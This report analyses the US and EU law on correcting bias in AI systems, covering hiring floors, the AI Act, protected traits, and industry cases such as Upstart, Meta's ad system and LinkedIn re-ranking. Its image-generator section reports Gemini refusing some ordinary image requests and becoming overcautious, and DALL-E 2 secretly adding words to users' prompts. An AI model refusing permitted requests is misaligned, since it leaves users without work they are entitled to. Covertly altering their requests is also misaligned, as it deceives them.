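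The obvious fix is a group welfare constraint. The developer could penalise the model for repeating sales offers to users who seem confused, and test it on conversations with older and disabled people before release. This is much safer legally than a hiring floor, because other customers lose nothing they had a right to. The EU directives on age and disability don't cover shopping, so extra protection for these users doesn't conflict with those directives. The developer could also apply the rule to anyone who seems confused, whatever their age, which would protect more people without singling anyone out.

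The text of the ban does not mention sex, race or religion. The preamble does list ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose social situation can make them vulnerable, so the ban covers some of these groups. The Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that a system does not automatically exploit poor people if it harms them by accident, through biased data. It may do so if the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully, can foresee serious harm and does nothing. A developer that ignores an audit showing such discrimination could therefore face more legal risk than if it had never run one.

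The ban only prohibits exploitation. It does not require a company to give disabled customers better prices or older applicants more interviews, and a developer who used it to justify either would face the same objection as the vendor with the floor.

### Fines and missing standards

Breaking one of the bans can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). For most high-risk duties, and for providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion that ignores Article 10 therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks up to €600,000. Misusing special-category data separately violates the GDPR, which sets a maximum fine of €20 million or 4%.

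National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, but the Commission's AI Office supervises any hiring tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that xAI built on Grok, for example, but not one that an independent vendor built on Grok. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys its orders.

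Developers still lack an official technical method for meeting the bias duties. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. The unfinished standards include prEN 18283, a draft on managing bias. An international specification from 2024, ISO/IEC TS 12791, already describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine learning, but following it gives developers no special status under the Act.

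Drafting the standards is controversial because the committees will in effect decide which bias measures count as good practice. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Once the EU officially publishes a bias standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duties in the AI Act. That presumption will not extend to the equality directives, so a rejected applicant can still sue over a model that fully followed the standard.

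## Does the answer depend on which group is named?

Some discrimination laws protect people on both sides of a trait, while others protect only one side. In the hiring example, a floor for group B means seven people in group A lose their interviews. If the groups are racial, those seven can sue. If group B is instead applicants over fifty, the seven younger people who lose interviews have no claim under the federal age discrimination statute.

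### Race, sex and religion

Title VII protects men as well as women, white applicants as well as Black applicants, and Christians as well as Muslims. After *Ames*, they all have to meet the same standard of proof, so a floor for any one of these groups could lead people outside it to bring the same claim.

The three traits differ more under the Constitution, which matters if the employer is a government. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race. They also apply it when a government prefers one religion over another, as the Supreme Court unanimously repeated in 2025 in a case about a Wisconsin tax exemption. For sex, the Court requires an "exceedingly persuasive justification", a demanding test that governments sometimes pass. A city therefore has a slightly better chance of defending a floor for women than one for a racial group, and almost no chance of defending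 one for Catholics.

Title VII also lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job truly depends on it. Race can never be such a requirement under Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, but it can be in the EU.

Religion is the only one of the three that carries a general duty to accommodate. An employer must adjust its rules for a worker's religious practice unless this would impose substantial costs on the business, a test the Supreme Court set in 2023 in the case of a postal worker who would not deliver on Sundays. If a model marks down applicants who can't work on Saturdays, the developer can train it to disregard this when the reason is religious, even if it still marks down someone who plays football on Saturdays. The duty is to remove a conflict between a job rule and a person's practice, whatever their religion, so it doesn't justify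 a minimum number of Jewish or Adventist hires. The EU directives contain no comparable duty.

### Disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars claims of discrimination based on a person's "lack of disability", under a clause that Congress added in 2008 (U.S. Code, *Miscellaneous Provisions*, 2023). According to employment guidance on the accessibility website Corada, this means a person without a disability cannot complain that an employer treated a disabled person more favourably.

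A floor for disabled applicants is therefore one of the safest hiring floors under federal law, but it is hard to build. The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* notes that the Act limits what employers can ask about disability, so the developer may not know which applicants the floor covers. The model could also meet the floor by picking applicants with mild hearing loss and rejecting blind ones, who could still sue.

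The ADA also requires some special treatment. An employer must make reasonable accommodations for a disabled worker unless they would cause undue hardship. In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the Supreme Court said preferences will sometimes be necessary to give disabled people equal opportunity.

EU employment law requires reasonable accommodation for disabled people too, and some countries also set employment quotas. Germany requires employers with at least twenty jobs to fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy, and France has a similar quota of 6%. These quotas apply to the employer's workforce, so they don't require a floor in the model, but they give a German employer a much better reason to set one for disabled people than for an ethnic group.

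Pregnancy and maternity also get special protection. Since June 2023, US employers have had to accommodate limitations related to pregnancy and childbirth. EU law treats unfavourable treatment of a pregnant worker as direct sex discrimination, and it lets countries reserve some leave for mothers. This protection covers the physical effects of pregnancy and birth, not childcare in general. In 2010 the Court of Justice rejected a Spanish rule on leave for feeding a baby because it treated working fathers worse than working mothers, although either parent could give a bottle. A developer who trains a model to ignore CV gaps caused by childcare should therefore do so for fathers too.

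### Better speech recognition for people with speech impairments

Suppose a voice assistant mishears 40 of every 100 words spoken by people whose speech is slurred, often by a stroke, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. The developer fine-tunes it on more recordings of such speech, and the figure falls to 15. The figure for everyone else stays at 5.

Nobody is worse off, so there is little to complain about. Even if the figure for everyone else rose to 6, people without disabilities would have no claim under the ADA. Corada's *Amendment of ADA Title II and Title III Regulations* reproduces the rule for businesses open to the public, which bars claims that a disabled person received a reasonable modification that someone without a disability didn't.

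The developer should still check the results for other groups. If the new training makes the model worse at understanding Spanish accents, and an employer uses it to score recorded interviews, Hispanic applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim.

The law seldom requires this improvement. An employer that uses voice interviews must accommodate an applicant whom the software can't understand, but could do so by letting the applicant type the answers. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, similarly requires phones, computers and many online services to offer an alternative to voice input.

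### Age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers who are at least forty. In 1997 General Dynamics and its union agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were already fifty. Workers in their forties sued, and the EEOC took their side. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004) that the statute does not stop an employer from favouring an older worker over a younger one.

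Justice David Souter relied on what Congress knew when it passed the statute. In a 1965 survey, almost three in five employers had age limits for new hires, most often between 45 and 55. Nobody at the hearings seems to have complained that employers favoured older people. Souter also thought a Congress worried about the young would hardly have left everyone under forty unprotected.

Critics thought this avoided the main issue. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Ruling* objects that the justices never asked whether discrimination against the young is wrong, even though their reading lets an employer refuse to hire any young people. *Cline* is still binding, although it is hard to reconcile with *Ames* because the age statute, like Title VII, protects any "individual".

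A developer who relies on *Cline* has to choose the age carefully. A model could meet a floor for applicants over forty by picking 42-year-olds and rejecting 63-year-olds, and the 63-year-olds could then sue. State law can also be stricter. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court let a bank executive sue over his claim that the bank had fired him at 25 for being too young.

The Constitution gives governments a lot of freedom to treat people differently by age. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made state police officers retire at fifty, although Robert Murgia, the officer who challenged it, was in excellent health. Age is not a suspect classification, so a government needs only a rational reason for using it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted this point in its June 2026 opinion and did not address disparate-impact claims over age.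 Its constitutional objections therefore don't extend to the age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday.

EU law also protects the young. Seda Kücükdeveci had worked for a German company since she was 18, and it dismissed her when she was 28. German law did not count work before age 25, so her notice period was based on three years' service instead of ten. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that this was age discrimination.

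But EU law allows even direct age discrimination if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate social aim, such as getting unemployed people back to work. A floor for older applicants might qualify under a national law with that aim. An employer that simply prefers experienced-looking people would have a much weaker case.

### Tribal members and veterans

The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with Native American tribes, prefers Native Americans when it hires. Other employees challenged this as racial discrimination, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the preference in *Morton v. Mancari* in 1974. The Court called the preference "political rather than racial" because it applied only to members of federally recognised tribes. The rule also required at least one-quarter Indian ancestry, so the distinction between political and racial is less clear than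 the Court's wording suggests.

Title VII has its own exemption, which lets a business on or near a reservation publicly announce a preference for Indians who live on or near one. A mine beside a reservation could therefore announce a floor for these applicants, but an employer in Chicago could not. The developer would also need to know where applicants live, which a racial label such as "Native American" doesn't show. In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to extend *Mancari* to a Hawaiian election in which only people with native ancestry could vote. The nearest EU counterpart is probably a treaty protocol that allows Sweden and Finland to reserve reindeer herding for the Sámi in their traditional areas.

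Title VII does not make veterans a protected group, but it leaves in place the preferences that other statutes give them. For example, when federal agencies rank applicants by numerical score, eligible veterans get five or ten extra points, much like a weight in a model.

Veterans' preferences mostly help men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on a Massachusetts civil service exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The Supreme Court upheld the preference in 1979 because the state had adopted it to help veterans, not to keep women out. A private employer that gives veterans extra weight without a statute authorizing it could face a disparate-impact claim from women. In 2000 the European Court of Justice found that a German priority for people who had done compulsory service disadvantaged women, but allowed it because it only made up for the delay that service had caused in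 men's careers.

### A crisis-response rule for minors

Child-protection laws come closest to requiring a group welfare constraint. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had regulated consumer chatbots by June 2026. These laws mainly cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship, and many exempt customer service and business tools.

California has since gone further with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to withdraw from friends and family. Families can sue over some violations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot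 behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

New York followed in October by banning a dozen chatbot features for users under 18, including suggestions that the chatbot is a real person. The ban takes effect on January 1, with penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). An Oregon law that starts the same day lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

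Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot on this principle: "If a user under 18 mentions suicide, give them a crisis line, stop any role play and alert a parent." This would break the law because it leaves out adults. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the state laws require companies to refer users in crisis to help, whatever their age. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law* also lists the referral among the duties owed to all users.

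The developer should therefore train the chatbot to refer everyone and add the parental alert for minors. Referring everyone also covers minors whom the company mistakes for adults. If it mistakes one in ten, the original rule would leave 100 of every 1,000 minors in crisis without a referral.

Adults have little basis for a discrimination claim over the extra protection, since the federal age statute covers employment and *Murgia* lets states treat age groups differently. Free speech is a more serious objection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. New York's terms are also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends" and prohibited behaviour begins.

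In the EU, the Charter gives children a right to the protection and care they need, and the AI Act bans exploiting their vulnerability. The equality directives don't prevent fine-tuning a model to protect children, because they cover age discrimination only at work.

### The traits compared

In the last column, a floor means a minimum interview rate. For children, it means a minimum level of safety in a chatbot.

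| Trait | US position | EU position | Is a named-group floor lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Protects every group | Protects every group | US: barred without a valid affirmative action plan, doubtful with one. EU: doubtful |
| Sex | Protects both sexes | Protects both sexes; allows some positive action | US: as for race. EU: doubtful, though *Badeck* helps |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Duty to accommodate | Special protection around birth | Adjustments required; a floor is doubtful |
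| Religion | Protects every religion; duty to accommodate | Protects every religion; no general duty to accommodate | US: barred for most employers. EU: doubtful |
| Disability | Protects only disabled people; duty to accommodate | Duty to accommodate; countries may set quotas | US: allowed. EU: allowed under many national laws; some require workforce quotas |
| Older age | Protects workers over forty against preferences for the young | Protects all ages, with broad exceptions | US: allowed federally, barred in some states. EU: doubtful without a social aim |
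| Tribal membership | Political status in *Mancari*; exemption near reservations | No close counterpart | US: allowed near reservations, otherwise doubtful. EU: doubtful |
| Veterans | Statutes authorise preferences | Possible indirect sex discrimination | US: allowed or required by some statutes. EU: doubtful |
| Children | State chatbot laws | Charter rights and the AI Act | US: required in some states. EU: allowed |

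### Extra weight for one ethnic group

Suppose a developer gives the interests of one ethnic group twice the weight of everyone else's, and the hiring model again changes who gets seven interviews. The exemptions for disability, older age and veterans don't apply, so the weighting could lead to the same legal claims as a racial floor in both the US and the EU.

A fixed weight is even harder to defend than a floor, which has no effect if the group would reach it anyway. A weight of two keeps favouring the group even after it has overtaken everyone else. This makes it hard to call the weight a temporary remedy or show that it is no larger than necessary.

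### Groups defined by two traits

Separate floors for women and for Black applicants can fail to protect Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for 100 interviews, and the model picks 26 white men, 29 white women, 29 Black men and 16 Black women. Women get 45 interviews and men get 55, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.82, so both floors are met. But the model selects Black women at only 0.55 times the rate of white women.

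US courts have disagreed about whether a discrimination claim can combine race and sex. In 1976 a federal judge in Missouri refused to let Black women do so in a claim against General Motors, but an appeals court accepted a combined claim in 1980, and other courts have followed. New York City requires audits of hiring tools to report results for combinations of race and sex. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice refused to recognise a combination of age and sexual orientation if neither trait alone would support the claim, but the EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises combinations that include sex.

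Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes, so if a developer responds with a floor for Black women, white women and Black men could both object. Adding a trait with one-sided protection, such as age, doesn't make the floor safe either. If the floor is for women over fifty, a thirty-year-old woman has no federal age claim, but a man of any age can still sue for sex discrimination.

### Dialect and language

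A developer can also name a group by how its members speak or write. Title VII doesn't list language or dialect, but either can stand in for race or national origin. Manuel Fragante, a Filipino immigrant, scored highest of more than 700 people who took a test for clerical jobs in Honolulu, but the city rejected him because of his accent. A federal appeals court ruled for the city in 1989 because the job involved talking to the public all day. The city would have had a poor defence if the job had involved little speaking, such as filing.

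Training a chatbot to understand African American English is fairly safe legally, because the chatbot doesn't need information about anyone's race and it improves for everyone who writes in that dialect. A developer can also stop a hiring model from scoring applicants lower for using the dialect when it has nothing to do with the job. But if the developer adds points for the dialect to get more Black applicants hired, the dialect is a proxy for race and carries the same legal risks as any other proxy.

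### Rules against demeaning content

Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from demeaning Muslims. The developer could train it on the rule "never demean Muslims" or "never demean people because of their religion". The broader rule protects Muslims just as well, so a developer that chose the narrower one would struggle to explain why it had left everyone else out.

The narrow rule fails a swap test because it protects Muslims but not Jews. If a city uses the chatbot, a resident could argue that the city prefers one religion. If a private employer's chatbot insults a Jewish employee, the employee could cite the rule in a harassment claim as evidence that the company knew how to prevent such insults but protected only one religion. The same reasoning applies to race.

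A rule that covers everyone doesn't have to produce the same number of refusals for each group. If most requests for demeaning answers are about Muslims, most refusals will be too. The developer can also use more training examples about Muslims if tests show that the model demeans them most often. It should then run a swap test to check that the model applies the rule equally.

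## What have developers done to reduce bias, and how well has it held up legally?

Developers have used several of the methods described earlier in real products, some for most of a decade. No court appears to have decided whether any of these corrections was an unlawful preference. The legal record so far consists of settlements, agency complaints and bank examinations. There is better evidence on whether the methods reduce bias than on whether they are legal.

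### Hiring tools that pass the four-fifths rule by design

pymetrics, a start-up that the hiring-software company Harver bought in 2022, scored job applicants on short computer games. An employer's successful staff played first, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like them. It then tried the model on a separate set of players who had stated their sex and race. If the selection rates failed the four-fifths rule, pymetrics changed the model and tested it again. The model it released never received anyone's sex or race.

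Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the software and reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that it did what pymetrics said. pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its staff were co-authors. A bigger limitation is that the audit covered the four-fifths rule but not whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job. If they don't, the employer is choosing more or less at random, which would also produce nearly equal selection rates.

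Researchers at HireVue, which scores recorded video interviews, tested two corrections on real interviews in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023). One removed features that both widened the gaps between groups and made the predictions worse. The other added a penalty for group differences to the training objective. Both narrowed the gaps without making the scores less predictive, and the penalty worked better. Removing features is legally safer, because dropping a useless feature is like dropping Duke Power's diploma requirement, whereas the penalty changes people's scores in order to change the group result.

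Vendors that use these methods rely on the four-fifths rule and on the passage in *Ricci* about designing a test before anyone takes it. The pymetrics method is hard to distinguish from a floor, because the company kept adjusting the model until the ratio was high enough. If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, a vendor that built its product around a 0.8 ratio will have no federal employment rule to cite for that number.

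In March 2025 the ACLU filed the best-known recent complaint against HireVue, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who was denied a promotion at Intuit after a HireVue interview. The complaint, made to Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC, was not about favouring anyone. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI scoring. Whoever is right, a four-fifths test by race and sex would not have shown whether the software worked for deaf applicants.

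### How lenders search for fairer models

Lenders have the most experience reducing bias, because US law has banned discrimination in credit for about fifty years and bank examiners check whether lenders comply. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about what lenders do. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team.

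Developers usually start with the model's inputs. Some lenders sort them into green, yellow and red lists, and ban the red ones as likely proxies for race or another protected trait. Developers then compare approval rates or prices between groups, using race estimated from surnames and addresses. If the gap is large enough, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.

Most lenders look for a less biased model by "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, then put the input back and try the next. Several interviewees thought this no longer works for complex models, where many inputs together carry the same information. A few lenders train thousands of models with different settings and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that lose no more than 1–2% of performance.

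Some lenders accept no loss of accuracy to reduce bias. One interviewee described modelers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance drift by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why the same loss becomes unacceptable when it would reduce a racial gap. That's a good question, although a lender could answer that it can't prevent drift. The fair-lending team only advises, so a business executive can reject a less discriminatory model and accept the legal risk.

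To avoid disparate treatment claims, many lenders keep group data away from the engineers who build the model. At some, the engineers can't see the test results either. One engineer said the fair-lending team would tell them to change the model without saying what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its engineers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

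This separation helps a lender argue that nobody put race into the model, but it helps less under the broad reading of *Ricci*, because someone still looks at results by race to choose among the finished models.

The interviewees worried more about examiners than about lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." That pressure has fallen now that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has finished removing disparate impact from its credit regulation, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the statute itself covers disparate impact. Their sample left out small lenders and state regulators, so practice elsewhere may be weaker.

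### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart makes software that decides on and prices loans for banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this but agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its model using real data.

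Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race. But Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the monitor's threshold for looking further. The monitor then trained alternative models and compared two of them with Upstart's.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
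|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group to at least 90%. Upstart is paid per loan, so it would have earned more in fees from either model, while its partners would have borne the losses.

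Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether 4.8 points matter. The monitor calculated that the error of Upstart's own model could easily differ by 10 points from one sample of borrowers to another. Because Upstart was willing to use its model despite that uncertainty, the monitor thought it should accept any alternative within the same range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart wanted to test both models on the same borrowers and measure the difference directly.

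Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because chance affects both models equally. It doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a bank. The monitor tested this by training a simpler pair of models on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the monitor had used the later loans when deciding which inputs to drop.

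Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. Upstart and the monitor still disagreed when the monitorship ended. The monitor, Relman Colfax, conceded in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing.

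Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations. It now looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. It told the monitor it had a stronger technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back to the first during training. Upstart planned to use this mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost.

Before the monitoring began, Upstart had already made a more openly race-conscious correction. Its model grades colleges by what their graduates earn. Upstart now compares minority-serving colleges, which it defines by the racial make-up of their students, with the average for such colleges. Suppose that average is $40,000 and the average for other colleges is $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it like a college in the other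 group whose graduates earn $55,000. A white graduate of the minority-serving college benefits as much as a Black one, but the adjustment still depends on race, and a rejected applicant from another college could challenge it. No court seems to have considered such a claim.

### Can a plaintiff afford to find an alternative?

A lender can train thousands of models, but under Title VII the plaintiff has to prove that a better one exists, usually without the company's data or computers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with fewer resources.

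A model of a given size can only be so accurate at each level of group disparity, and these limits form a curve on a graph. If the company's model lies on the curve, the company can't reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. If the model lies well above the curve, there are fairer models that perform as well. Tracing the curve for a large model normally requires training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for the curve's shape, so a plaintiff can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and extrapolate to the large one.

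The plaintiff still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. Judges might be more willing to order a company to disclose these than the model itself. But Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data and for one measure of disparity, the difference in selection rates. The method also shows only that an alternative probably exists; it doesn't produce one. An employer would surely object that nobody can check whether a model that hasn't been built is job-related, and a judge who follows the Office of Legal Counsel would probably agree.

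### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads. VRS is meant to make the audience that sees a housing ad resemble the audience eligible to see it.

If men receive half of all ad views in the eligible audience but only 40% of the views of one housing ad, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduces the variance by raising or lowering Meta's bids in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a person sees. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, but the program that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. For ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required a variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by race.

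In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS from outside Meta. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads, for things like golf and a hair product, and turned on VRS for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. In all 18 pairs they tested for race, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible audience from the VRS ads, which biases the results in its favour. Still, very different ads reached similar audiences, so VRS clearly had some effect.

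With VRS on, an ad also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. A gap penalty allows this kind of levelling down. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

The settlement also counted views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It gave small and large ads the same weight. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt the largest 19% of ads, which got 79% of the views, and still meet the racial target, though they don't show that Meta did this.

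Meta said it would use VRS for job and credit ads too, ProPublica reported, but nobody required it to meet the same targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users got 55–60% of the views, close to the 60–65% without VRS and well above the 43–44% when they labelled it as housing.

A court approved the settlement but never ruled on whether Meta had broken the law or VRS was lawful. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The last compliance review listed on the department's case page dates from 2024. Meta does not appear to have said whether it has kept VRS since oversight ended, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it. The department's position has also changed. In 2022 it had Meta adjust its algorithm to alter the racial make-up of an ad's audience, but in 2026 its Office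 of Legal Counsel described neutral actions with that kind of purpose as discrimination, at least in employment.

The settlement didn't cover Europe. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Dutch users. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives Meta a reason to correct such bias in Europe, even though American regulators have stopped pursuing it.

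### LinkedIn's search results

LinkedIn adjusted the results of its recruiter search tool after the model had scored candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). LinkedIn calculates the share of women among everyone who meets the search terms, then keeps the share of women in the top results close to that figure. It focuses on the top results because few recruiters look far past the first page.

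Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women, but only six of the 25 results on the first page are. LinkedIn's program fills the page from the top, normally taking the highest-scoring person left for each position. If men or women have fallen below their share so far, it takes the highest-scoring person from that group instead. The new first page has ten women, and four men move down to the second page.

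In a test on real searches, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, and LinkedIn saw no significant change in business measures such as how many messages candidates accepted. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of the recruiting tool. The test didn't show whether employers hired more women. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) later found in an experiment that fairer rankings generally help under-represented candidates, but how much they help depends on the job and the candidates.

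LinkedIn could compare this to *Duffy*, where an employer advertised more widely and a man faced more competition as a result. Recruiters can still read the second page. But the program uses each candidate's inferred sex to rank them, which is riskier than using it only in training. LinkedIn also finds candidates for employers, so it looks more like an employment agency than Workday does, and Title VII bars agencies from discriminating in referrals. No man appears to have sued over being moved to the second page, perhaps because he would have no way of knowing it had happened.

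### Hidden instructions in image generators

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL-E 2, which had mostly drawn white men when users asked for, say, a chief executive. The system now varied people's race and sex when the prompt didn't give them. OpenAI said users were twelve times as likely to describe the images as diverse after the change. It didn't explain the technique, but users soon found that when they asked for a person holding a sign without saying what was on it, some signs read "black" or "female", apparently because the system had added those words to the prompt.

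Google took a similar approach much too far with Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

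Discrimination law barely applies to either case, because nobody lost a job, a loan or a flat. A refusal to draw a white family also applies to every user who asks, whatever their race. The strongest legal argument is deception. A customer who asks for one thing and secretly gets another has roughly the complaint the FTC described in its 2026 proposal. That argument is weaker against OpenAI, which had announced that it was changing the images.

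The Gemini incident mattered more politically than legally. The White House cited the model's historical errors in its order on which AI models federal agencies may buy. People who think bias correction makes models less truthful now use the incident as their standard example. They are right about Gemini, although the errors arose because it applied a rule meant for people of unspecified race to people whose race the prompt had already established.

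### Symmetric methods in language models

Chatbot developers can avoid most of these problems by testing whether the model treats people alike. OpenAI did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers gave it the same requests under different names and had another model compare the answers. In one case, an older version of ChatGPT took "ECE" to mean early childhood education for Jessica and electrical and computer engineering for William.

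Answers were equally good overall, and fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The model that compared the answers agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race, so the racial results are less certain. Reinforcement learning had reduced the stereotypes, but Demir and colleagues found that it widened differences in quality, so developers need to measure both stereotypes and quality.

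Some researchers have gone a step further. Demir and colleagues trained a model to pass the swap test, and Karvonen and Marks edited out a model's internal signals of race and sex. Both methods come from published experiments, and no company appears to have announced using either in a hiring product. They carry low legal risk because they are designed to favour no group, but they can still change who gets an interview. If a model had favoured women, some women would lose interviews once the signal was removed, but they would struggle to argue that they had a right to that advantage.

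Stopping a model from using signs of sex doesn't always fix the reason it used them. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring model after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most people blamed Amazon's mostly male hiring history. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have lacked some information relevant to the job and used signs of sex as a substitute. If so, even a model trained on fair hiring decisions could have had the same fault, and Amazon would have needed better information about the applicants to fix it.

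### Published principles

The companies that train chatbots on written principles have moved towards neutral wording. One principle in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude favoured a very broad group by having the grading model prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience. Anthropic replaced that list of principles in January 2026 with a much longer document. Under it, Claude should weigh many considerations, including fair and equal treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups, and should refuse if a business using it tries to make it discriminate illegally against users.

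OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about treating groups symmetrically. Versions since 2025 instruct the model to apply the same standards to all demographic groups, advantaged or disadvantaged. This is roughly the principle behind a swap test, which checks whether a model responds differently when only the group named in the prompt changes.

A plaintiff would find little to use in either document. The phrase "vulnerable groups" is the most open to challenge, because someone has to decide who is vulnerable, and a lawyer could ask to see how the graders decided. Neither company has published measurements of how much these sentences change the model's answers, so their effect on any group is unknown.

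### How the methods compare

| Method | Measured effect | Main legal weakness in the US | Legal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring models that must pass four-fifths | Equalises selection rates, with mixed evidence on job performance | Works much like a floor | No ruling on the correction |
| Lenders' searches | Smaller gaps, if the lender accepts some loss of accuracy | Choosing a model for its racial results | Bank examinations |
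| VRS | Racial variance under 10% for ads labelled as housing; fewer people reached | Changes delivery to match group shares | Settlement that a court approved |
| LinkedIn's re-ranking | Representative searches up from 33% to 95% | Uses inferred sex to order candidates | None found |
| Hidden image instructions | More varied people, and historical errors | Deception | None found |
| Swap tests and removing group signals | Smaller differences in answers | Little, if quality holds up | None found |
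| Neutral principles | Unknown | Depends on how graders apply them | None found |

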